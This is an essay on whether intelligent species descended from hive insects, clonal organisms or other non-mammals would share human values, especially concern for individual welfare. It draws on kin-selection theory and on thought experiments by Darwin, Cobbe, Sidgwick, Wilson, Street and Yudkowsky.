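# What intelligent minds descended from hive insects, clonal organisms or other non-mammals might value

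## The question and the biology it rests on

Humans descend from mammals that reproduce sexually, raise few young and live in groups with some hierarchy. Much of what people value, such as the life of a child or fair treatment by the powerful, may owe something to that history. The question is whether an intelligent species with different ancestors would value the same things. Those ancestors might have lived in colonies as ants do, reproduced by cloning themselves, or been other non-mammals, such as birds or octopuses. Much of the question concerns individual welfare, meaning how well life goes for one subject, counted for that subject's own sake and not for its use to a group. Most human moral codes give individual welfare some weight, but it is less clear that a mind descended from hive insects would.

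The death of a child shows how much weight humans can give to one individual. Parents grieve more intensely for a child than people do for a spouse or a parent, according to *Grief and Bereavement in Parents After the Death of a Child*, and they have higher risks of depression, heart disease and early death afterwards. Losing a child is also associated with worse depressive symptoms where child deaths are common, as Smith-Greenaway, Weitzman and Lungu (2024) found in Balaka, Malawi, in *Child Death and Mothers' Subsequent Mental Health in a High-Mortality African Community*. As recently as 2015, mothers in Malawi had a 40 percent chance of losing a child. The researchers compared bereaved mothers with other mothers in one sample, and interviewed 1,490 women four times in a year in another. They found that living under the threat of such a loss also harmed mothers' mental health. These results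 are evidence against the argument, made by some historians and anthropologists, that intense grief for a child belongs to societies where children rarely die and that parents elsewhere protect themselves by staying detached.

Honeybee colonies routinely lose members. Khoury, Myerscough and Barron (2011), in *A Quantitative Model of Honey Bee Colony Population Dynamics*, modelled a colony whose queen lays 2,000 eggs a day. A worker takes three weeks to grow from egg to adult, works inside the hive for a while, and then survives less than a week of foraging on average. In the four real colonies used to check the model, workers lived about 22 to 27 days as adults, though bees that overwinter can live up to eight months. The colony persists for years. In the model, forager deaths matter only as a rate. The population settles at a stable size unless the average foraging life drops below about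 2.8 days, when the colony can no longer replace its workers fast enough and collapses.

The comparison is uneven because the Malawian study measured what mothers feel, while the bee model only calculates population numbers. The model doesn't show what a bee feels, if she feels anything, when a nestmate fails to return. But it does describe a way of life in which successful colonies steadily lose and replace members, and one can ask how a reflective mind would view having evolved from it.

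### Hive life, clonal life and the mammalian pattern

Biologists call a species eusocial ("truly social") when group members care for the young cooperatively, generations overlap, and some members breed while others help and breed little or not at all. *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies leads to the false perception* credits the word to Batra and its later, wider use to Michener and E. O. Wilson, all of whom had insects in mind. Ants, termites, and some bees and wasps are eusocial. A typical ant colony has one or more queens, many female workers and a few males. Queens and workers are castes, which are classes of colony members that differ in role and often in body form. Some species also have soldiers.

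Helpers are not always sterile. *Altruism in nature* points out that workers in most ant species can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, though the vast majority never activate their ovaries. So a worker's abstention from reproducing often needs explaining, and evidence discussed later about how colonies enforce it bears on whether their members' interests coincide.

The best-known mammalian candidate for eusociality is the naked mole-rat, an African rodent that lives in underground colonies, usually with a single breeding queen. *The naked truth*, a review of disputed claims about the species, reports that fewer than 1 percent of individuals reproduced in laboratory studies. Whether the species counts as eusocial depends on the definition. Some biologists reserve the term for species whose members become specialised castes before sexual maturity, which would exclude the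 mole-rats, and *Workload distribution in wild Damaraland mole-rat groups* notes that subordinate females start to breed once they leave their birth group. Others extend the term to certain aphids, thrips, shrimps and beetles. The label matters less here than the fact that naked mole-rats nurse their young and have two sexes, like other mammals, while nearly every member of the colony forgoes breeding. They are therefore one of the few animals in which we can look for the effects of hive life without all the other differences that come with a non-mammalian ancestry.

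A clonal lineage reproduces without sex, so its members are genetically identical apart from new mutations. Some animals do this by budding, in which part of the parent grows into a complete organism and then separates. Others rely on parthenogenesis, the development of unfertilised eggs. Parthenogenesis does not always produce exact copies, because in some forms the egg still goes through meiosis, the cell division that reshuffles genes in sexual species. Even where meiosis is absent, genetic identity between parent and offspring has largely been assumed rather than measured. *How clonal are clones?* tests this assumption in the water flea *Daphnia magna*. Clonal and colonial life can also occur together. In some parasitic wasps, a single egg divides into many embryos, and some of the resulting larvae serve as soldiers for the rest.

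Four traits of the human lineage contrast with these ways of living. Mothers feed infants with milk, which ties at least one adult closely to each newborn. Offspring are few and stay dependent for years, so a parent who loses one loses a large share of a lifetime's reproduction. There are two sexes, so a child carries only half of each parent's genes and mates can have conflicting interests. Finally, humans descend from apes that compete for rank. This last trait is the least uniform of the four, even among close relatives. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, an Oxford philosophy thesis, observes that social species range from "egalitarian" to "despotic" and that squirrel monkeys show little dominance within their groups.

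All four traits occur together in humans, so it is hard to tell from human evidence alone which trait matters for which value. Animals that have only some of the traits are more informative. Many birds, for example, feed helpless young without producing milk.

### Function, motive and considered value

Selection favouring worker bees that die for the colony is different from worker bees wanting to die for it, and both are different from intelligent bees thinking it right to do so. It is easy to infer each claim from the one before, and the taste for sugar is a useful example for distinguishing them.

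People evolved to like sweetness because sweet foods usually provided energy and were rarely poisonous. Mogensen uses "function" to mean whatever effect of a trait led selection to spread it, so the function of liking sweetness is to get calories safely. A child reaching for a biscuit, however, wants the sweet taste rather than the calories. Satisfying that desire usually serves the function too, but artificial sweeteners satisfy it without providing the calories.

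Someone who learns what sugar does to teeth and metabolism, and thinks about what kind of life she wants, may decide to eat very little of it, even if she craves it as much as before. In the UK, only 9 percent of children and 19 percent of adults keep within the recommended limit on free sugars. Price and advertising presumably explain part of that gap, but the inherited taste for sugar probably explains some of it too.

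The same separation applies to helping. In biology, an act is altruistic if it reduces the actor's own reproduction and raises that of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that intentions play no part in this definition, so an insect can qualify without thinking at all. The encyclopedia's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* defines psychological altruism as caring about others' welfare and benefiting them for their own sake. Selection theory, including Hamilton's rule on when selection favors helping relatives, deals directly with the biological kind. A species could be full of biological altruists and contain no psychological ones. A person can also act from psychological altruism, such as by adopting an unrelated orphan out of love, and may gain nothing in reproductive terms.

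Function is connected to value by a kind of motive that the philosopher Sharon Street calls an evaluative tendency. Her paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) describes it as an unreflective inclination to experience something as "called for". Her simplest example is a bird that feels some pull towards feeding its chicks. Street argues that selection worked on tendencies like this one because they were plausibly heritable, whereas a full judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you" probably is not. Selection therefore influenced human moral judgements indirectly, through tendencies that people could notice in themselves and disown.

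The values of most interest here are considered values, those a mind still endorses after it has learned the facts and reflected on its inclinations. An intelligent ant would probably feel an urge to defend the nest, but it is much harder to say whether it would still endorse that urge on reflection if acting on it meant that it or someone else would die.

### From ancestry to considered values

Ancestry can explain traits that usefulness doesn't. Mogensen's example is the whale's tail, which lies flat and beats up and down, while a fish's tail stands upright and beats from side to side. Whales gain no advantage from having a horizontal tail. They have one because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing the spine vertically, and selection adapted that existing motion for swimming. Human morality could likewise be a workable solution to the problems of living together, with a form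 that depends on the kind of animal that had to solve them.

For this to hold of considered values, ancestry must affect what kind of social life a species leads, social life must affect which motives its members inherit, those motives must affect the norms they come to share, and the norms must affect the values they hold on reflection. Any of these four links can fail, and even fairly reliable links leave a good deal of doubt about the whole chain. If each held with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 41 percent of the time. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these probabilities. A broken link would show that ancestry is a poor guide to what the species values, not that the species shares human values.

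Related animals often live very differently, as mole-rats do from most other rodents, so a species' place on the evolutionary tree does not determine its social life. E. O. Wilson, an entomologist and one of the founders of sociobiology, raised the possibility in a lecture published as *Comparative Social Theory* (1979) that there may be only one route to a civilization, requiring a large brain, communication by sight and sound, and a mammalian sort of society. This would undercut the question, because hive insects would have to become rather like mammals before they could hold considered values at all. Wilson very much doubted that there was only one route, but thought the idea worth exploring.

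The step from social life to motives is also weak, because animals can cooperate with very little motivation. When older honeybee foragers share food with younger bees, they pass on ethyl oleate, a chemical that Khoury and colleagues describe as delaying the age at which the younger bees start to forage. The colony ends up with a sensible balance of nurses and foragers without any bee needing to care about it. If the ancestors of an intelligent species cooperated mostly by such means, the species might inherit less devotion to the group than its social history would suggest.

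Norms can differ from motives or even oppose them. Mogensen interprets many human moral rules as attempts to manage an innate drive for dominance, which would mean the rules oppose that drive. Norms can also vary among people who share the same ancestry. Mogensen reports an experiment by Abarbanell and Hauser in which rural Mayan villagers in Mexico judged harm done by acting no worse than harm done by failing to act. Urban Mayans, like most people in large online surveys, judged the action worse.

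Philosophers disagree about how far reflection can take a mind from the values it evolved with. The encyclopedia entry on morality and evolutionary biology argues that reflection can be fairly independent of evolution. People reason their way to results in quantum field theory that no instinct prepared them for, and a person who learns that evolution has biased her towards her own group can correct for it. Street replies that we can only test a value against other values, which evolution has also influenced. If Street is right, a philosopher descended from hive insects could revise its values a great deal and still arrive at ones that humans would not.

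Some apparent differences in values would also be disagreements about facts. Suppose an intelligent termite sees nothing wrong in sacrificing workers because it believes that workers feel nothing. A human who came to share that belief might agree. The interesting disagreements are the ones Mogensen calls brute, which don't come from differing beliefs about non-moral matters or from bad reasoning. "Phyletic contingency" is Mogensen's term for the claim that a distantly related species with a very different social life would have evolved moral beliefs that conflict with ours in this way.

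No one can observe such a species, so all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Thought experiments, such as Darwin's about people reared like hive bees, can show that a set of values is coherent and expose human assumptions, but they can't show that anything would evolve to hold those values. Selection theory can identify conditions under which self-sacrifice or conflict should spread, but not what the animals feel. Studies of humans and other mammals can test whether compassion grew out of parental care, or a sense of fairness out of living in a hierarchy. For the later links, though, humans are the only reflective species available to study. Observing insects, clonal animals, birds, fish and octopuses can establish that a behaviour occurs without mammalian ancestry. It seldom settles what the animal experiences, and none of these animals is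 known to debate its norms.

Some biologists would object to any attempt to predict what such minds might value. Stephen Jay Gould, whom Mogensen quotes, thought evolution so dependent on accident that nobody could have predicted the mayfly from its remote ancestor. Mogensen accepts that such predictions are speculative but points out that Gould allowed for some regularities, such as left-right symmetry in multicellular animals that move. The fit between a species' moral norms and its social life might be another.

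## Thought experiments about intelligent bees, termites and lions

Charles Darwin expected a species' conscience to fit its way of life, and he used the hive bee to show how odd such a conscience might look to outsiders. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. Social instincts make an animal enjoy its group's company, feel some sympathy with other members and help them. As its memory improves, past actions keep coming back to mind. Hunger and anger fade once satisfied, but the social instinct persists. An animal that ate while a companion starved will therefore compare a faint memory of hunger with a social feeling as strong as ever, and regret what it did. Language then lets the group tell each member how to act for the common good, and habit strengthens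 the tendency to obey.

Many kinds of animal could acquire a conscience in this way, but their consciences need not agree. Darwin wrote that if people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would see a reason to stop them. He based this on real behaviour. Worker honeybees get rid of the colony's males, called drones, and queens kill rival queens. A reflective worker who spared her brother would feel roughly as a human does after letting down a friend.

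By "conditions", Darwin could mean upbringing or inheritance, and raising human babies in a hive would not give them a worker bee's instincts. Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* (2010), notes that Darwin does not separate an animal's surroundings from its inherited make-up in this passage. The rest of the chapter suggests that he meant inheritance, because he attributes the hatred between bee relatives to natural selection.

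A bigger problem is that Darwin's example assumes a bee that feels sympathy, though he never looked for sympathy in real bees. He calls sympathy the foundation-stone of the social instinct and thinks the group's opinion can guide only animals that feel it. His evidence for sympathy comes from dogs, baboons, crows and a blind pelican whose companions had apparently fed it, and he explicitly passes over insects when he surveys social animals.

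### Cobbe's objection

Frances Power Cobbe was an Irish philosopher who believed in a moral law, rooted in God, that binds every rational being. She lent Darwin a translation of Kant while he was writing *The Descent of Man*, and he sent her advance sheets of the book. Her review, *Darwinism in Morals* (1871; reprinted in Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe*, 2022), called his views on conscience the most dangerous since those of Bernard Mandeville, who had argued in the previous century that private vices benefit the public. If Darwin was right, she wrote, human morality was only "the provincial prejudice" of one little world, and better-informed people on Mars might smile at it.

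Cobbe accepted that different species could have different duties. She compared ethics with geometry. A geometer knows that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but someone still has to measure a particular field to see whether the theorem applies. In the same way, everyone ought to be benevolent, but what benevolence requires depends on the circumstances. Nobody would have a duty to feed the hungry in a world without hunger, and immortals could not commit murder. Cobbe would not have objected if Darwin had meant only that bees would have different duties because their circumstances differed. But she took him to mean that the principles themselves could be reversed, because she could not see how any version of benevolence would cover workers killing drones.

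She also argued from human history. Many peoples had killed infants or the old because they found it useful, she wrote, but nobody had ever seen its usefulness make it a moral obligation. Her examples are weak because they rest on Victorian hearsay about Fuegians and the Chinese, which is a poor guide to how people feel about their customs. But she did find a gap in Darwin's example. Killing drones may be useful to a hive, and bees may have an instinct to do it, but neither fact makes a reflective bee see it as a duty.

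Human instincts also worried Cobbe. Stone's *Darwinism and Morality in Frances Power Cobbe* reports that she thought it plausible that evolution had disposed people to compete and to trample the weak, and that morality therefore needed a source outside nature to resist these instincts. One can accept that human morality often opposes instinct without accepting her theology. If it does, a bee's morality might also oppose some of the bee's instincts.

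### The good of the hive

John Morley, a journalist who later became a politician, instead treated the bees as a clear case of morality growing out of the conditions of social life when he reviewed Darwin's book in the *Pall Mall Gazette* on 12 April 1871. Darwin welcomed this reading in his letter *To John Morley*, written two days later. Among intelligent bees, he wrote, the principle of acting for the good of all the members of the community would "still have held sovereign sway". On the same day Emma Darwin wrote to F. P. Cobbe, passing on her husband's answer and wondering whether it would reconcile Cobbe to the imaginary bees. It evidently did not, since Cobbe wrote in *Agnostic morality* (1883) that ten years of observation had left her more convinced than ever that the theory was deadly.

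Darwin's answer uses Cobbe's distinction between a principle and its application. Bees and humans would share the principle of serving the community, and bees would apply it by killing drones. But in his letter he moves from the good of "all the members" of a community to the good of the species, as if one followed from the other. Killing a drone may help the hive, for instance by saving honey for the winter, but it is not good for the drone, who is also a member of the community.

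Someone who cares about each member and someone who cares only about the group will agree about most things, such as defending the nest or storing food, but they will disagree about how to treat the drone. Darwin came close to this point in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), where he presumed that Cobbe was objecting to a social duty that injures individuals. He replied that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. That explains why the instinct exists, but it does not show that intelligent bees would care at all about the drone's own welfare, and Cobbe thought they would lack this part of human morality.

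Darwin did think that social life protects individuals to some extent. In a March 1874 letter to the American freethinker Francis Abbot, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, he suggested that even the lower social animals are obliged "not habitually to kill each other", because otherwise the species could not live in society. This is a reason to expect some rule against killing in any society of intelligent animals. The rule could still allow killings that suit the colony, as when Darwin's bees kill drones and spare queens.

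Morley doubted that natural selection had shaped human ideals for as long as Darwin supposed. He told Darwin in March 1871 that communities also select the characters they admire, through their opinions, laws and traditions, and that these pass "in the air" from one generation to the next. If bees had such traditions, their ideals might diverge from their instincts.

### Sidgwick's milder bee

In 1872 the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, reviewed a book in which Cobbe had reprinted her essay, and remarked that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" of the hive's population problem. Stone reports that Sidgwick thought Cobbe had misunderstood Darwin, whose point was only that different actions promote the general happiness in different circumstances. Sidgwick's bee still faces overpopulation, but her greater intelligence leads her to a kinder way of dealing with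 it.

Darwin answered in the 1874 edition that humans had faced the same problem, and that many of the peoples he called savages had solved it through customs that included killing baby girls. He doubted that the bee's method would be any milder. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings kindness. But the same chapter contains a better argument for Sidgwick's view than Sidgwick's own. Darwin wrote that as small tribes united into larger communities, people would see by the simplest reasoning that they should extend their sympathies to the whole nation, and after that only an artificial barrier would keep them from including all of humanity. Eventually people came to sympathise with animals too. If a worker bee sympathised with some of her nestmates, similar reasoning might lead her to include the drones, and Darwin does not explain why it would fail.

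Lillehammer argues that Darwin's reply to Sidgwick also creates a problem for his reply to Cobbe. If killing drones is right for bees because the instinct serves their community, then infanticide was right for any people whose community it served. Darwin does not show that infanticide failed to serve the peoples who practised it, and he would probably not have wanted to approve of it. He never says when a change of circumstances makes different conduct right and when it only makes people believe it is right. Lillehammer quotes the philosopher Richard Joyce, who makes a similar complaint and asks whether the bees' fratricide would be irrational.

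In 1876 Sidgwick answered the worry that evolution discredits morality by pointing out that the capacity for higher mathematics developed even later than the moral faculty, yet nobody distrusts mathematics for that reason. Lillehammer thinks this misses the point, because moral beliefs could easily have evolved to be very different, and that is much harder to believe of elementary arithmetic.

A more promising defence relies on the axioms in Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), which he thought any clear-headed person could see to be true. According to one of them, the good of any individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. A bee who grasped this axiom could not ignore the drone's good, but she could still kill him if the rest of the hive gained more than he lost.

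Another of Sidgwick's axioms is that one ought to aim at one's own good. He admitted that this can conflict with the good of others. He thought that reason could not resolve the conflict unless an afterlife rewarded those who sacrificed themselves, so non-rational impulses would have to decide. Lillehammer observes that at least some of these impulses would be sympathies that depend on how a species evolved. In humans they include a strong attachment to staying alive, while in a bee they might favour dying for the colony. A bee and a human could therefore accept all of Sidgwick's axioms and still make opposite choices about self-sacrifice.

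### Wilson's termite civilization

Wilson opened his 1979 lecture in the voice of a termite. The speaker's ancestors were fungus-growing termites that evolved larger brains, grew to ten kilograms and learned to write in pheromones, the chemicals termites use to signal to one another. Their universities teach the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities". The speaker lists the principles of termite morality and calls most of them self-evident and universal. Wilson does not explain where each principle comes from, so the table pairs each one with the termite trait that most likely suggested it.

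| What the termites value | The likely source in termite life |
|---|---|
| Darkness and the deep, fungus-rich soil | These termites live in closed nests and grow a fungus for food |
| Colony life, amid war and trade between colonies | Termites cannot live long outside a colony, and neighbouring colonies fight; the trade is invented |
| The sanctity of caste | Workers, soldiers and breeders have different bodies |
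| The evil of workers having young | Workers normally do not breed |
| Deep love for siblings who can breed, which turns to hatred when they mate | Winged males and females leave, pair off and found colonies that may become rivals |
| The rejection of personal rights | No single behaviour; colony life in general |
| The pleasure of pheromone songs | Termites communicate largely by scent |
| The pleasure of eating from a nestmate's anus after shedding one's skin | Many termites lose their gut microbes when they moult and get them back this way |
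| The joy of cannibalism, and of giving up one's body when sick or injured | Termites eat dead and injured nestmates, which recycles scarce nitrogen |

For most of these values, Wilson takes something termites do and has his speaker approve of it. The match is not always exact. Feeding from a nestmate's hindgut occurs mainly in termites that digest wood with the help of single-celled gut organisms, and the fungus growers from which Wilson's speaker descends are not among them. The rejection of personal rights matters most for individual welfare but has the least support. A colony can gain from eating an injured worker, but this does not show that the worker would agree to it if she could think it over. Wilson supplies that agreement himself by having his speaker say that it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat.

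The speech is partly a satire on the quarrel over sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. In it, termite scholars in the humanities refuse to believe that fishes and baboons can teach them anything about termite nature, and a few think conditioning could change termite ethics in almost any direction. Wilson was serious, though, in claiming that human morality occupies "only a tiny section" of the space of possible moralities. He expected each intelligent species to have its own inherited predispositions, unless all civilizations turn out to need a roughly human kind of society.

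Wilson's joke also bears on Sidgwick, whose axioms seemed as self-evident to him as the termites' principles seem to them. If any species could feel this way about its own morality, the feeling cannot show that a principle holds for every species. But Wilson's termites have the feeling only because he wrote it into their speech. Real termite philosophers might find the love of darkness self-evident but doubt that it is right to eat the injured.

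Later in the lecture Wilson argues that humans mostly care about the next several generations at most, a subject the termite speech leaves out. He says this is to be expected where selection acts mainly on individuals rather than on whole populations. People value themselves and their close relatives far above most of their contemporaries, but they value distant descendants more evenly, because after hundreds of generations everyone alive will be about equally related to them. Wilson does not apply the argument to insects. If it is sound, a species whose colonies competed as units for many generations might plan further ahead than humans do, and might put the colony's future before the comfort of its living members.

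Wilson returned to alien morality with the philosopher Michael Ruse in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986). They found it easy to imagine an intelligent species whose members regard cannibalism, incest, killing parents and eating one another's faeces as highly moral. They argued that humans might do such things, and feel certain that they were right, if humans had evolved from a different stock. Ruse and Wilson concluded that no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species. The example does not establish this, because Cobbe could have granted that such a species is possible and said that its members were mistaken. It does illustrate that a strong sense of being right could accompany very different norms, which is all that a forecast of another species' values requires.

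### Lions, bonobos and social insects

Sharon Street uses imaginary species more cautiously, presenting her evolutionary claims as speculation and her argument as conditional on their being roughly correct. She begins with judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as that one should help one's family and return kindness. She then imagines the opposite judgements. A creature that saw danger as attractive and kinship as a reason to attack would walk off cliffs and assault its own young, so its tendencies would soon disappear.

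The reversed judgements show that selection rules out some values but leaves many others that would have served a different animal well. Even the rule about kin has exceptions, since among Darwin's bees hostility to certain close relatives helps the colony. Street's three counterfactual species have tendencies that already work for living animals.

She first supposes that humans had evolved to be more like lions. Males would often feel that the situation called for killing young that were not their own, and females would not hold it against them. Humans more like bonobos, apes closely related to chimpanzees, would feel that many kinds of situations called for sex with many kinds of partners. Humans more like social insects would care overwhelmingly about the welfare of the whole community and very little about their own survival, which would seem good to them only as far as it helped the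 others.

Street concludes that if our basic evaluative tendencies had been very different in their general content, our considered judgements would have been very different too, "in loosely corresponding ways". "Loosely" leaves room for culture and argument to change a great deal. Lion philosophers might still outlaw killing cubs, just as humans outlaw many things they feel an urge to do, but their morality as a whole would differ from ours in ways that one could trace to the tendencies they started with. Perhaps they would forbid killing a rival's cubs but readily forgive it as a crime of passion. A looser claim is easier to defend, but it also predicts less, and Street does not say how far reflection could take the lions before their judgements stopped corresponding to their original tendencies.

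Lions and bonobos are mammals, so if Street is right about them, mammalian ancestry alone does not produce human values, and how a species mates and lives together also matters. Of her examples, only the insects lack mammalian ancestry, and they differ from humans in so many other ways that we cannot tell which difference is responsible for their different values.

The lions also raise the problem of whose tendencies would become the norm. A male who kills cubs can father his own sooner, but the mother loses offspring she has already spent months on. Lionesses sometimes band together to defend their cubs against incoming males. A talking lioness might therefore object to the killing after all, and lion morality would depend partly on which sex had more influence over it. Street describes no such conflict among her social insects, because she gives the whole species one set of tendencies.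 Darwin gave worker bees and mothers different duties, but described none of them objecting.

### A fictional species that eats its young

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a science-fiction story, so it is evidence only of what a writer can make coherent. The crew of a human starship meets aliens they call the Babyeaters. Each adult has far more young than the group can support, and the adults eat most of them. By then the young can think and talk, and they do not want to die. In the species' fictional history, parents who spared too many of their own offspring did so at the expense of everyone else, and eating their young became the mark of a good member of the group. The aliens now treat the practice as the core of morality and are horrified that humans do not share it.

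Many real animals produce far more offspring than can survive, and some fish eat part of their own brood. Yudkowsky's aliens care a great deal about the deaths of their young, although an intelligent species with this history might be expected to be as indifferent to them as people are to the loss of most seeds from a tree. Eating their young proves their loyalty only because they feel it as a sacrifice. The large number of young explains why some must die in the story, but the group politics Yudkowsky invented explains why killing them became a virtue. A different history could have led the same species to have fewer young, which would be close to Sidgwick's milder solution.

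The story also has a third species, which has abolished suffering among its own members and is appalled that humans let their children feel pain. It regards humans much as humans regard the Babyeaters. All three species are intelligent and believe they are acting well. Readers can easily imagine them understanding one another's reasons completely and still disagreeing.

### Giving an animal a human mind

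Each of these writers gives an animal human-style reasoning, leaves its instincts unchanged and assumes that the two would work together. The same method can be tested on chimpanzees, which groom their friends, compete for rank and look after their young for years, but also sometimes kill and eat infants. An intelligent termite that knew only chimpanzees and chose a shocking example might have imagined a civilization of apes that held infant-killing sacred. Humans share a fairly recent ancestor with chimpanzees, and although many human societies have practised infanticide, few have treated it as a virtue in itself. The termite would have come much closer to describing humans if it had chosen grooming, rank and long childhoods. Darwin could likewise have written about a sacred duty to feed one's sisters, which takes up far more of a worker bee's time than killing her brothers.

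An intelligent bee might do everything that Darwin expected of her without thinking of it as a duty. According to Darwin's own theory, conscience grows out of a struggle between impulses, when an animal remembers giving in to one and wishes it had followed another. If a worker's devotion to the hive were as overwhelming as Street imagines, she would rarely give in to any other impulse and would have little to regret.

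Hive insects' instincts would probably change if they became intelligent, because intelligence changes how an animal lives. A honeybee worker doesn't live long enough to learn a language or a moral code, so an intelligent worker would need a long childhood and a long life. Colonies would also have to be far smaller. Some fungus-growing termites today live in colonies of a million, but Wilson's imagined termites weigh ten kilograms each, so a million of them would weigh 10,000 tonnes. With fewer workers, each taking years to raise, every death would harm the colony much more than it does now. Selection would then favour colonies that protected their workers, although protecting workers because they are hard to replace is different from caring about them for their own sake.

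## What selection theory predicts about self-sacrifice and conflict

Darwin's bees, Wilson's termites and Street's social insects put the colony first because their inventors gave them that disposition. It is less obvious how selection could produce it, since a worker who dies defending the nest leaves no offspring to inherit it. The disposition can last only if her death helps others who carry it. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how much help is enough, which depends on how closely she is related to those she helps.

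### Hamilton's rule

By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a helpful act when r × b > c, where c is the number of offspring the actor loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry a variant that the actor carries. It differs from the overall share of DNA that two animals have in common, which is very high for any two members of a species. When a variant that makes its bearers helpful is new, almost nobody has it, but a bearer's full sibling has an even chance of having inherited it from the same parent, so r is 1/2.

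If an act leaves the actor with two fewer offspring, selection favours it only when the recipient gains more than 2/r offspring, where r is the relatedness between them.

| Recipient | r | Break-even gain to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-mate | 1 | 2 |
| Full sister in ants, bees and wasps | 3/4 | 2⅔ |
| Full sibling in a two-parent species | 1/2 | 4 |
| Brother in ants, bees and wasps | 1/4 | 8 |

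Fractions of an offspring make sense here because the rule concerns averages over many such acts. Selection favors helping a clone-mate whenever the recipient gains more than the actor loses, even if the actor dies.

People applying the rule can easily count the same offspring twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, illustrate this error with full siblings who all help one another. If each animal is credited both with the extra offspring it has thanks to its siblings and with those its siblings have thanks to it, selection seems to favour helping whenever b exceeds c. An act that left the helper with two fewer offspring and gave a sibling three more would then appear to spread, when selection would remove it. Hamilton avoided the error by crediting each gain only to the animal whose act caused it.

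Selection can maintain both helpful and selfish animals in the same population. In the simulations in *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold*, some helpful variants that only just satisfied Hamilton's rule spread through only part of the population, leaving a stable mixture of the two types.

### Sisters, brothers and termites

The values of 3/4 and 1/4 come from haplodiploidy, the sex-determination system of ants, bees and wasps. A female develops from a fertilised egg and has two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. A male develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set, from his mother, so all his sperm are genetically alike. Full sisters therefore share all their paternal genes, which make up half of their genes, and on average half of their maternal genes, which adds another quarter for a total of 3/4. A brother has no father,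 so he shares none of his sister's paternal genes and on average half of her maternal ones, which makes 1/4.

The break-even gain for a brother falls from eight to four if one counts his actual young. He has no sons, and each of his daughters counts double because she inherits all of his genes, rather than the half that offspring normally inherit from a parent.

In ants, bees and wasps, a female is more closely related to her full sister than to her own daughter. Hamilton suggested that this might explain why eusocial species are so common among these insects and why their helpers are always female. But it gives no advantage to a worker who helps her mother raise equal numbers of sisters and brothers. Her relatedness is 3/4 to sisters and 1/4 to brothers, which averages to 1/2, the same as her relatedness to her own young.

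A worker could do better by raising mostly sisters, but only while other colonies did not do the same. If the whole population had three females for every male, each male would father three times as many daughters as each female bore. A brother would then be worth 3 × 1/4, or 3/4, the same as a sister. The worker's own young, raised in the same proportions, would also average 3/4. Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen (2019), in *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis*, explain that this apparently cancels the advantage of helping, though they then propose an extended version of Hamilton's idea.

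Termites are another problem for the haplodiploidy explanation because they are not haplodiploid. Both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, and workers can be male or female. According to *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, eusociality has evolved about 10 to 20 times, roughly half of them in species without haplodiploidy. Many haplodiploid species have no sterile workers. Haplodiploidy may still matter somewhat. Da Silva (2022) calculates in *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera* that it lowers the help a worker must provide by 30 percent under certain sex ratios.

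Termite workers with the same mother and father are no more closely related to each other than human full siblings are, so unusually close kinship cannot explain why termite societies differ from ours.

### One pair for life

Families with a single mother and father may nevertheless have been important. A young adult in such a family can leave and raise offspring, to whom her relatedness is 1/2, or stay and raise siblings, to whom her average relatedness is also 1/2. These figures cancel in Hamilton's rule, so according to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, rearing siblings need be only slightly more efficient than rearing offspring. For example, selection would favor giving up two offspring if that let her mother raise 2.1 more young. This is easier to meet than the gain of four in the table, because the extra young there were nieces and nephews, who are more distant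 kin than siblings.

Multiple mating makes the condition harder to meet. If the mother mates with n males who father equal shares of her young, a helper's average relatedness to her siblings falls to 1/4 + 1/(4n). With two fathers, she must raise about 2.7 siblings to make up for two lost offspring, and with ten fathers about 3.6. The parents must also stay together for life, or a helper could end up raising half-siblings. Boomsma (2009) argued in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* that permanently sterile castes have arisen only in families with lifelong monogamous parents. But monogamy does not itself make staying advantageous, and many monogamous animals have no workers because their grown offspring do better by leaving.

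Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) tested the idea in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* by placing the mating habits of 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants on an evolutionary tree and inferring those of their ancestors. Eusociality evolved independently nine times in these insects. In all eight lineages with data, females originally mated with a single male. Mating with many males, as honeybee queens do, evolved later.

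In an email to Scientific American for *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson objected that the study by Hughes and colleagues left out many lineages that never became eusocial. The criticism is fair, because if nearly all solitary bees and wasps also mate once, single mating would appear at every origin of eusociality even if it had no effect. Hughes and colleagues also could not tell whether single mating came before social life or arose along with it.

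Their second result, which is harder to dismiss, is that high levels of multiple mating, with more than two effective fathers, occurred only in species whose workers had lost the ability to mate and so could no longer become ordinary queens. This would be expected if close kinship was needed to get workers to stay, but mattered less once they could not leave to breed. But large colonies might have favoured both changes separately, since their queens need a lot of sperm and their workers can specialise.

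Monogamy may not be strictly necessary for helpers to evolve. In the model from *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, they could evolve even if queens mated two or three times, provided colonies grew fast enough. At the growth rate observed in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, however, they could evolve only if queens mated once.

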